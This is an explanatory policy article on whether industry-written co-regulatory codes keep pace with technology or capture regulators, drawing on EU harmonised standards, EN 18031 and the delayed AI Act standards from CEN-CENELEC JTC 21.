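# Co-regulatory codes for fast-moving technology: whether they stay current, and when they capture regulators

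## What a co-regulatory code is, and how to tell whether it is current or captured

A co-regulatory code is a set of detailed rules that industry writes, wholly or in part, and to which the law or a regulator gives some effect. Such codes are a form of co-regulation, in which industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves, backs or enforces them. European makers of toys and lifts design their products to such codes. American children's websites can join privacy programmes that work on the same principle, and Australian social media companies answer to a regulator under codes that industry associations drafted. More recently, the European Union has extended the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, through a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

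Critics of co-regulatory codes mostly make two complaints. The first is that a code may fall behind the technology, so that firms comply with rules for products nobody makes any more. The second is that the industry may use its role in drafting the code to get rules that suit it. Both complaints are hard to check without fixed definitions of "current" and "captured".

### Why legislators leave the detail to industry

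Laws on technology tend to be passed late and then remain unchanged. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, which he described in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives two reasons why regulation lags behind technology. First, an American agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft, take comments, analyse the impact and consult other agencies. This can take years, and the agency may have to repeat the process to change the rule later. Second, regulators do not work in the laboratories where the technology changes, so they hear about developments late.

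Their best example is the EU's AI Act. European officials had spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve a particular use. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no particular use and passed a hundred million users within two months, and legislators had to rework the text. A second example is weaker. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used at least 10^25 computing operations to train it, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set the threshold at 10^26. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones on far less computing power. Several commentators went a little far in concluding that the Californian figure would have been obsolete before it took effect, since both texts let officials amend the number and analysts disputed how little DeepSeek had really spent.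 But amendment is a formal procedure too, so the episode still supports the narrower point that a technical figure in a statute dates quickly.

It is sometimes sensible to wait before regulating. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, notes that regulators who rush to write rules for a new technology may see it fizzle out, or may write bad rules because they know too little. Legislators who leave the detail to industry hope to avoid choosing between acting early with little knowledge and waiting to learn more. They set the aim in a statute, which can stay the same, and leave the details that change to people who already know the technology and whom the state would struggle to hire. Mueller and Yoo cite private salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, and add that expertise in one use of AI does not transfer well to another, so a few generalists in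 an agency would not be enough.

### Who writes, who approves, who enforces

Co-regulation divides the work of writing, approving and enforcing rules between industry and a public authority. It falls between self-regulation and direct regulation. Under self-regulation, firms write, adopt and police the rules, with no legal backing. Under direct regulation, a legislature or an agency writes and approves the rules, perhaps after long consultation with firms, and officials and courts enforce them.

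Labels are a poor guide to what kind of regulation a scheme involves. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, argued for self-regulation of AI and offered FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, as a model. But FINRA is a fairly strict form of co-regulation, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules, and it can fine or expel brokers.

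The *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), between the European Parliament, Council and Commission, defined co-regulation as a method in which a law sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies, unions or non-governmental organisations, with reaching them. It defined self-regulation as those parties adopting guidelines among themselves and for themselves. The agreement ruled out both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake, and where rules had to apply uniformly in every member state. Codes on hate speech or AI are hard to reconcile with the first exclusion, though a new agreement replaced the 2003 text in 2016.

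Under the same agreement, the Commission had to check each draft code against the law, and the law could give Parliament and the Council two months to suggest changes or object. The law also had to set out what would happen if firms did not comply or the code failed. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* records that a parliamentary committee recommended that Parliament refuse any co-regulation law that did not explicitly provide for verification and for "call-back", a way to return the matter to the legislature. Some regulators have a more direct fallback, the power to write binding rules themselves if the industry's code is late or inadequate.

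### What legal effect a code can have

Two codes with identical wording can have very different consequences for a firm, depending on their legal effect. The main kinds are listed below, roughly from loosest to tightest.

| Legal effect | A firm that follows the code | A firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | A court or regulator may count it in the firm's favour | Can show in other ways that it met the law |
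| Comply or explain | Reports that it complies | Must give its reasons in public |
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities take its product to meet the law until someone shows the contrary | Must show by its own means that the product meets the law |
| Safe harbour | The regulator treats it as compliant with the law | Faces the ordinary legal rule |
| Registration by a regulator | Meets a duty that now covers its whole sector | Risks an order to comply, and then penalties |

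If a person sues for negligence over an injury from an AI system, the developer can point to its adherence to a widely accepted technical standard as a sign that it took reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo stress that this evidence is not conclusive, and the court may still find the standard too low. "Comply or explain" comes from company law. Companies on the main British stock market report against a national code of corporate governance and may depart from it if they explain why. Shareholders then decide whether the explanation is good enough.

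A bad code does more harm when its legal effect is stronger. If a court treats a code only as evidence, it can disregard a weak one. Under a safe harbour, a weak code becomes, in practice, the legal requirement for every firm it covers until somebody withdraws the approval. Registration creates a different problem because it can bind firms that had no part in drafting the code, including some that did not exist at the time.

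Giving a code legal effect also slows updates. When the law attaches a presumption or a safe harbour to one edition, a better edition gives firms no protection until an official approves it too.

### What makes a code current

Three measurements describe how well a code keeps up with the technology. Drafting time runs from the decision to write the code until the text is final. Approval time runs from the final text until the code has legal or official effect. The revision interval is the time between one version taking effect and the next.

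A code takes time D to draft and time A to approve, and a new version replaces it after time R in force. Counting from the end of drafting, the text is A old when it takes effect and A + R old when it is replaced, so its average age in force is A + R/2. If drafting takes 24 months, approval takes 6 and the new version follows after 36, the text in force is 24 months old on average and 42 months old at most. Anything the drafters settled at their first meeting and never reopened is D + A + R, or 66 months, old by the end.

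Drafting time does not appear in the average, but it limits how far anyone can lower that average. If work on the next version begins only when the last one takes effect, R cannot be shorter than D + A, which here is 30 months. A regulator that demanded a new code every year would get one only by having drafters start the next version before the current one took effect, or by letting them amend the code in pieces. A figure of 42 months probably doesn't matter for lifts, but it spans several generations of frontier AI models.

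A code can be current and still be useless. Drafters can update it every six months but require very little each time, or require a great deal that nobody checks. An old code can still work well, particularly if it sets a result and leaves the method open, as a limit on chimney emissions does. Mueller and Yoo doubt that AI suits rules of that sort, because its risks are many-sided and hard to reduce to a single measure. If they are right, codes for AI will have to prescribe tests and procedures in detail, and Mueller and Yoo accept that such detail goes out of date soonest.

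A text can also be written too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), backed by many governments, planned a complete architecture for computer networks before engineers had much experience of what networks needed, and the result was elaborate and impractical. The engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force, who approved a protocol only after they had seen working versions of it, produced the standards that the internet uses today. Someone judging by dates alone would have rated the ISO project highly. Dates can therefore establish whether a code is current, but establishing whether it works takes evidence of what firms did differently because of it.

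### What makes a code captured

Modern argument about capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and resources, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Firms might seek subsidies, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices, but Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. For instance, American oil refiners had import quotas that cost the country $5 billion a year or more. A cash subsidy would have been cheaper for the public, but the refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since Congress created it in 1938.

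Stigler's thesis has held up better than his evidence for it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and that his data are also consistent with legislatures serving the public. One of his two statistical tests compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks. Stigler thought this was because railways fought the truckers only on short routes, where the two competed. But thinly populated states also have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only for the public might have chosen the same limits.

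Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wrote their definition with this trap in mind. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will always turn some up. On their definition, regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to suit the firms it governs, and when those firms meant this to happen and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges it therefore has three things to establish:

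1. what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that benchmark and towards the industry's interest;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may lead scholars to miss some real cases. A motive is not enough to meet it. Neither is a letter that is a favourite piece of evidence among capture theorists, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president in 1892 to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to share the railways' view. The letter records a prediction but doesn't show what the Commission went on to do. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest American example to a complete case, but even there they find too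 little proof that the airlines' own action brought about the policy.

The first part of the test, defining the public interest, is easier than usual for a co-regulatory code. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the aims of duly enacted statutes as the public interest, and such a code normally operates under a statute that states the code's purpose. A purely voluntary code has no such statute, which makes capture harder to establish. The third part, industry action, is harder to apply because firms are meant to take part, so the fact that they wrote the text does not prove capture. The evidence has to connect something they did, such as striking out a requirement or threatening to withdraw, to a specific departure from the statute's aim. Successive drafts and written comments are the natural places to look for it.

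Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefit but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced. A weakly captured code is therefore worth repairing rather than scrapping or replacing. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

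Capture can run in two directions. Stigler's concern was rules that shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened to save money, and they consider this the more typical complaint of recent decades. A single code could suffer from both, with heavy paperwork that large firms already do and light limits on the conduct that matters. Still, a burden on small firms does not prove that the rules were designed to hurt them. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views the blog Conversable Economist recounts in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), notes that large companies can more easily find the money to prove a new drug safe and effective, and that the American banking reforms of 2010 drove out many small banks, although both sets of rules had a public purpose. Politics can also lead to rules that favour small firms.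 Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

### Capture and plain incapacity

Regulators often approve poor codes because they have too few staff, or staff who cannot tell that the code is poor. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is corrosive capture only if the industry set out to cause it, though it looks much like corrosive capture from outside. An agency that lacks engineers needs money and the power to demand information. Rules against officials taking industry jobs, which are meant to prevent capture, will not help.

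Incapacity and capture can overlap, because firms can exploit a regulator's ignorance. Mueller and Yoo cite work by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on companies that gain control of American rulemaking by flooding it with technical material. When firms do this to get a weaker rule, they are capturing the regulator through its incapacity. The useful evidence in such cases is what the firms knew and what they told the regulator.

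Keeping industry at a distance can also make policy worse. The formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality* includes lobbying that only sways the regulator's preferences and lobbying that also produces information, which improves policy. In the model, industry produces this information partly because it hopes to sway the regulator, so making the regulator immune to influence is not generally best. The model cannot show how large this effect is in practice, but co-regulation likewise gives industry influence in exchange for information.

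### The case for industry-written standards, and the doubts

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are better than traditional government regulation, which they consider the realistic alternative, without claiming that they are ideal. Competition is central to their argument. When there are rival standards, users can pick the one that works, as they did when they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks, whereas a mandated specification binds everyone whether it is good or bad. The people who write private standards also know the technology first-hand, can start work without waiting for legal authority, and can write one text for firms in many countries.

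Mueller and Yoo concede that large firms can shape a standard to raise smaller rivals' costs, and that these firms employ full-time standards staff while civil society groups may struggle to attend at all. Standards bodies can also reach "consensus" without unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15 per cent of participants and most of them object, the other 85 per cent can in theory carry the decision after a sincere attempt to meet the objections. Mueller and Yoo would instead require consensus within each group of stakeholders and subsidise the poorer groups. They also rely on governments to maintain a credible threat of legislation, which resembles a fallback power but is not set out in statute.

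The claim about speed rests on reasoning and a few episodes, with no comparison of how long standards and regulations take. In one of those episodes, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium in the 1990s because they found the existing standards body too slow, so it is also evidence that standards bodies can be slow. Mueller and Yoo's argument also may not apply to co-regulation, because they are defending voluntary standards, which firms can drop for better ones. Once a regulator has registered a code, or the law has made it the cheapest way to prove compliance, firms lose much of that freedom, which removes the competition that was supposed to eliminate bad standards.

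## European harmonised standards for product safety

European harmonised standards are voluntary in law, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them often has to pay an outside assessor to show that its product is safe. The system dates from 1985, when the European Community adopted the New Approach. Before that, legislators tried to settle technical details in directives, and governments could argue over a single product for years. Under the New Approach, the law sets only "essential requirements", for instance that a toy must not endanger a child. Private standards bodies then work out the dimensions, materials and tests needed to meet them.

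### From request to citation

The procedure now in force comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), as later amended.

1. Parliament and Council pass a product law with essential requirements.
2. The Commission prepares a request that says what the standard must cover and by when. It consults the standards bodies and interest groups, and a committee of member states votes on the text.
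3. One or more of three recognised bodies accept or refuse within a month. They are CEN, which covers most products, CENELEC for electrical goods and ETSI for telecommunications. A technical committee then drafts by consensus.
4. The Commission and the standards body assess whether the draft answers the request.
5. If the standard satisfies the law's requirements, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This is called citation, and from that day a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity.

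CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, works under the same procedure.

Industry has most control over the text. The committees consist of national delegations, joined by representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests, and companies supply most of the experts. The Regulation requires standards bodies to encourage wide participation, and the EU pays some of the weaker groups to attend. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the Regulation found that more of these groups now take part, but that their impact is often limited because they lack money, staff and technical skill. Companies are direct members of ETSI, and the Commission complained in 2022 that some multinationals had more votes there than bodies representing all stakeholders. Parliament and Council responded that year by letting only the national standards bodies decide whether to accept a request for a standard,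 start work on it, and adopt, revise or withdraw it.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, cite it with restrictions or withdraw the citation later, but it cannot rewrite the text. A member state or the European Parliament can make the Commission decide by objecting formally. The Commission also has little power over a standards body that delivers late. The body risks losing its EU drafting grant, which is normally payable only if it meets the deadline in the request, but the Regulation provides no fine.

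Manufacturers of many products check their own compliance, and national market surveillance authorities make few spot checks afterwards. Ashton, in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, puts the number at 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. Between April and June 2025 the authorities checked toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55 per cent broke the rules, and laboratory tests showed 84 per cent to be dangerous. The authorities had picked these goods because they expected problems, so the figures do not describe the whole market. They do suggest that a better or newer standard would have done little for the people who bought those products, because the sellers were already ignoring the rules.

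### Six years on average

According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), a harmonised standard takes an average of six years to produce, including three years for drafting and reaching consensus. The Commission judged the Regulation "moderately effective" at shortening the process, but still considered the process much too slow. It also found that most of the standards now cited are more than five years old. Since drafting takes an average of three years, their oldest provisions date back more than eight years.

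DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital industry, complained in *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) that the Official Journal often lists editions of standards that national bodies withdrew several years ago and omits many newer standards that reflect the state of the art. Manufacturers who follow one of those newer standards may have to give up the presumption of conformity.

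In March 2026 members of the European Parliament discussed the delays with Stéphane Séjourné, a vice-president of the Commission, and someone put the average at eight years. In their statement *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market*, CEN and CENELEC objected to that figure and said that the Commission shares responsibility for the delay. Their *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* breaks the time down by stage, using the Commission's data for the first and last stages and their own for drafting.

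| Stage | Who is responsible | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting a standard that originates in Europe | CEN and CENELEC, with reviews by the Commission's consultants | 3.1 years |
| Drafting a standard based on international work | The same | 4.4 years |
| Offering the finished standard for citation | CEN and CENELEC | 0.3 years |
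| Citing it in the Official Journal | Commission | 0.9 years |

CEN and CENELEC cannot start for the first 1.7 years. Drafting then takes 3.1 to 4.4 years and approval 1.2 years. The two bodies conclude that they account for around half of the total, but in their own table, drafting and offering the text takes 57 per cent of the time for a European text (3.4 of 6.0 years) and 64 per cent for one based on international work (4.7 of 7.3 years).

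Part of the drafting stage is spent on reviews for the Commission. According to CEN and CENELEC, ordinary European standards, which have no such reviews, take 2.6 years to draft, or 2.7 if they are based on international work. Harmonised standards take about half a year longer if they originate in Europe and 1.8 years longer if they are based on international work. CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference to the extra procedures. These probably don't explain all of it, because a committee writing a harmonised standard also has to fit it to a particular law, which takes time even without reviews. But the comparison does show that consensus alone takes more than two and a half years. DIGITALEUROPE treats three years as the usual time and asks legislators to plan for it.

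The Commission attributes the delays partly to recurrent flaws in the drafts, its own added controls, the growing number of laws that need standards, and poor coordination. It also suspects that the three standards bodies have little incentive to speed up, because the Regulation allows no one else to receive the Commission's requests. Both sides have since shortened the last stage. CEN and CENELEC stopped offering standards in quarterly batches in 2025, and by 2026 the Commission had cut the time it takes to cite a standard from 0.9 to 0.7 years.

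### Two court rulings

The Commission's closer reviews stem from a dispute over crushed stone. An Irish building firm, James Elliott Construction, sued its supplier after stone under a Dublin building swelled and caused damage. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for that kind of stone. In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could interpret the standard, because it was part of EU law. A private body had written the standard and following it was voluntary, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published a reference to it, and publication had legal effects.

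After *James Elliott*, the Commission took more responsibility for the content of the standards it cited. It had outside reviewers, known as HAS consultants, check drafts against the request and the law, and committees had to revise and resubmit drafts that were reviewed badly. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission also wrote more detailed requests with tighter timetables, and sometimes refused texts that covered everything it had asked for. In its evaluation, the Commission defended the new steps as necessary but conceded that they had made the process more burdensome and less efficient.

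DIGITALEUROPE proposes that the Commission trust the vote of the national standards bodies. The Commission would check a standard's scope and formalities, report any doubts about substance to expert groups and the European Parliament, and cite the standard if nobody objected formally within three months. DIGITALEUROPE argues that this is safe because the Commission can withdraw the presumption of conformity later. However, the Commission found the formal objection procedure too long and cumbersome, so a bad standard could stay in force for some time.

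The second ruling followed from the first. Standards bodies sell the standards they write, and two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour because the standards were part of EU law and the public had an overriding interest in being able to read them.

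The ruling has also slowed citation, because many European standards reproduce texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC, which hold the copyright and went to court against the Commission. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reported in *Common Specifications*, a brief written ahead of the 2026 reform, that the Commission had received no standard based on ISO or IEC work for citation since March 2024. The ruling made the law easier to read, but it left manufacturers in fields that depend on international standards with older editions of those standards or none.

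### EN 18031: a standard cited with restrictions

The Commission's reviews have also caught weaknesses in EN 18031, a three-part cybersecurity standard for radio equipment. The EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 has requirements to protect networks, personal data and users' money, but they apply only to the kinds of equipment the Commission specifies. In 2022 the Commission applied them to a wide range of products, including internet-connected devices, radio-equipped toys and wearables, with effect from 1 August 2024. It asked CEN and CENELEC for standards the same year. The standards took longer than planned, so the Commission postponed the requirements to 1 August 2025, which gave every manufacturer another year without them.

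CEN and CENELEC finished the texts in 2024. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), dated 28 January 2025 and in force two days later, the Commission cited all three parts but withheld the presumption of conformity in four respects:

- Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" confer no presumption, because they contain explanations and examples and set no specifications.
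- All three parts let a manufacturer allow users to go without a password. A product that uses this option loses the presumption.
- The part on personal data lists several kinds of access control for toys and childcare devices, some of which may be incompatible with control by a parent. Without parental control there is no presumption.
- The part on money offers four ways to secure software updates, such as digital signatures. The Commission considered none of them sufficient alone for financial assets, and withheld the presumption for these criteria altogether.

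These restrictions affect manufacturers very differently. A manufacturer that requires a password can still assess its own product. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* makes an outside assessment mandatory for equipment that handles money and falls under the clause on updates, whatever its design. At the time of the guidance, 24 assessment bodies in the EU were competent to do this work.

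The password clause looks like what critics of industry-written rules expect, and it partly fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The directive provides the public-interest benchmark, and the clause departed from it in a way that favoured manufacturers. But evidence of intent is missing. The Commission's decision does not record who proposed the clause or why, and the drafters may have had in mind devices on which a password is impractical. The clause had survived a consensus process and a vote. Under DIGITALEUROPE's three-month rule, it would have conferred the presumption in full unless a government or the European Parliament had noticed it and objected.

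EN 18031 also shows that close review does not have to take many years. The Commission requested the standard in 2022 and cited it in January 2025, so drafting and approval together took less than three years, against an average of 4.3 for standards that originate in Europe. The legal deadline probably helped. But the Commission could only restrict the weak clauses, not replace them, so manufacturers have to read the standard alongside a list of exceptions until CEN and CENELEC produce a better edition.

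### Common specifications

As a fallback, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that manufacturers can follow instead of a harmonised standard to show compliance. The idea appeared in a 2016 directive on the accessibility of public websites and has since spread. Kommerskollegium counted ten product laws that provide for common specifications, and a simplification package called Omnibus IV proposed adding them to sixteen more.

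Industry groups objected that the Commission had not explained how it would write the specifications or whom it would consult. In a joint statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2025), they urged the Commission to fix the existing system first, including the constraints on HAS consultants. Kommerskollegium was also worried about openness, and pointed out that a specification based on ISO or IEC texts would face the same copyright dispute as the standard it replaced.

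The political deal on Omnibus IV, reached on 9 June 2026, partly addressed the critics' concerns. Ashton reports that the Commission may adopt common specifications without first asking the standards bodies, but only "as a measure of last resort", and must then explain which alternatives it tried. This power lapses after 48 months. The deal also encourages the Commission to publish the names of outside parties who help with the drafting. This is a sensible precaution because officials who lack technical staff may well turn to the same companies that sit on the standards committees.

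Some consumer and disability groups would go much further. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to replace the harmonised-standards system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission that includes legal and technical experts. The EESC's *Expert hearing* reports that Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a 2026 hearing that the Commission should stop outsourcing these standards and give the work to an accountable body. Both proposals would change who has the final say over the text, but industry's knowledge would still be needed.

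### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. It hopes to cut the average time from six years to four, and Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, reports an estimated saving of €300 million a year. The *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) article on EUbusiness, a news site, lists the main changes:

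- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure";
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under set conditions;
- interim documents that manufacturers could use to support conformity while the full standard is unfinished;
- help from other standards organisations when work is urgent or highly specialised;
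- free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories.

The four-year target would be ambitious even if committees drafted harmonised standards as quickly as ordinary ones, in 2.6 years. That would leave 1.4 years for the request, the offer and the citation, which together took 2.9 years in 2024. Deadlines for the drafters will therefore not be enough unless the Commission also roughly halves the time those three stages take. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has asked for binding time limits on the Commission too, with 9 to 12 months for a request. The Commission could save more time by citing existing outside specifications, which would avoid most of the drafting.

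Software developers have the most to gain from this. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a comment for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal and says the present rules adapt poorly to fast-moving technology. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, a Greek open-technology body, notes in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that many important software standards come from organisations that the EU does not formally recognise. It also points to a duty to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard. Such lists would make allegations of capture easier to investigate, although they would not show who had asked for a particular clause.

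In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) on 8 October, three small-business groups (Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation) complained that the proposal seems to confine their representatives to standards that support EU legislation. They also want a voice in the standards that small firms use to win customers and enter markets. Free access to standards will add costs for parts of the system, and the groups fear that the EU will cover these costs by spending less on sending small firms' experts to committees.

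Their other objection is that common specifications and additional standards organisations could fragment the system. This fear seems reasonable, since small firms already struggle to follow three bodies. The groups do see benefits in the proposal, above all that technical specifications could provide a presumption of conformity sooner. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, they again called for stronger representation. The 2012 procedure continues to apply until Parliament and Council agree on the text.

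## European standards for high-risk AI systems

By late October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards that the EU's AI Act needs for high-risk systems had completed the 2012 procedure. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants, assists the police or controls critical infrastructure. The Act requires their providers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. It gives little detail on how well they must do this, because legislators left that to the standards. Most providers will assess their own compliance, so the wording of the standards matters even more than usual.

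### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act, which became law only in August 2024, so the drafters spent their first year writing standards for a text that kept changing.

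The first deadline was April 2025. In February the Commission had a dozen officials review every draft, and they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the documents fitted together. JTC 21 missed the April deadline. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission revised the request in June 2025 to extend the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

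The Commission's original deadline was unrealistic. It gave the drafters 23 months, but a standard that originates in Europe usually takes 3.1 years. The one standard that JTC 21 has completed under the request took almost exactly 3.1 years from the request to the final text, so in that case at least, the committee worked at the usual speed.

### The shortcut of October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes, one of which was that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would receive the results "for information and final comments".

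The second change allowed a draft that did well in the public enquiry to skip the formal vote. Normally, anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry through a national standards body. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies then vote on the final text. Under the new measures, if a draft skipped the vote, the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition.

Experts on the committee protested. CEN and CENELEC replied to such concerns that they had consulted the EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. But commenting on a nearly finished text gives a group much less influence than helping to write it, especially if the group has no vote. Skipping the vote also creates a problem that CEN and CENELEC did not discuss. If the Commission cites the first edition, even a clause that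 commenters had shown to be faulty will confer the presumption of conformity until a second edition replaces it.

### The law waits for the standards

A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, reported that the Commission wanted the duties to begin only once support tools such as harmonised standards were available. The proposal set latest dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, but until then slow drafting of standards would have automatically delayed the duties.

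Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Their amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
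| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. This was the second time in a few years that late standards had helped to postpone a European safety law, after the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Although harmonised standards are voluntary, legislators have in practice been unwilling to enforce the law without them.

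The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Approval therefore took three months, compared with the usual 1.2 years. The text will still be 17 months old when the first high-risk duties begin.

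The other requested standards were still in development in late October. The most important is prEN 18228, on risk management ("pr" marks a draft). According to its *AI Risk Management* (2026) page, DIN, the German standards body, held its public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, which left seven weeks of the year to deal with the comments and publish the text. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as unfinished. JTC 21 has published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but that was not one of the ten areas in the request.

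### Fundamental rights and "acceptable" risk

A toy standard can specify how hard to pull on a part that must not come off, and any laboratory can repeat the test. The AI standards must also protect fundamental rights, such as a job applicant's right not to be discriminated against. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, say no harmonised standard had done this before. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites them in *Bias baked in*.

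The difficulty is greatest in Article 9 of the Act, which requires that the risk remaining after a provider's precautions be "acceptable". Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring system rejects qualified women than qualified men, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is a political choice that they have no special authority to make. The drafters also cannot easily stay vague, because the Commission reviews their work against a checklist that requires reproducible tests and leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

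Parliament and Council left the standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The bodies' draft on risk management would pass that decision on to providers. According to DIN's summary, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft lets providers set their own limits for acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, does the same for manufacturers in almost the same words, and a single document could hardly set one limit for both exam marking and power grids. But an outside assessor normally reviews the file of a manufacturer that makes a risky medical device, whereas most providers of high-risk AI will review their own. If the Commission cites the draft as it stands, a provider could choose a lenient limit, document it carefully and still have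 the presumption of conformity for risk management. Standards on particular subjects, such as bias, could reduce this discretion by setting their own limits.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every prescribed step against bias and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, conceded that standards bodies tend to prescribe processes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. This tendency probably helps explain why quality management came first, since a standard on that subject covers how a company organises and documents its work and can be written without deciding how much discrimination is too much.

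### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Even quality management caused a long argument. ISO and IEC already had an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI in an organisation. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. The editor of ISO/IEC 42001, a Microsoft employee, also edited the corresponding item in JTC 21.

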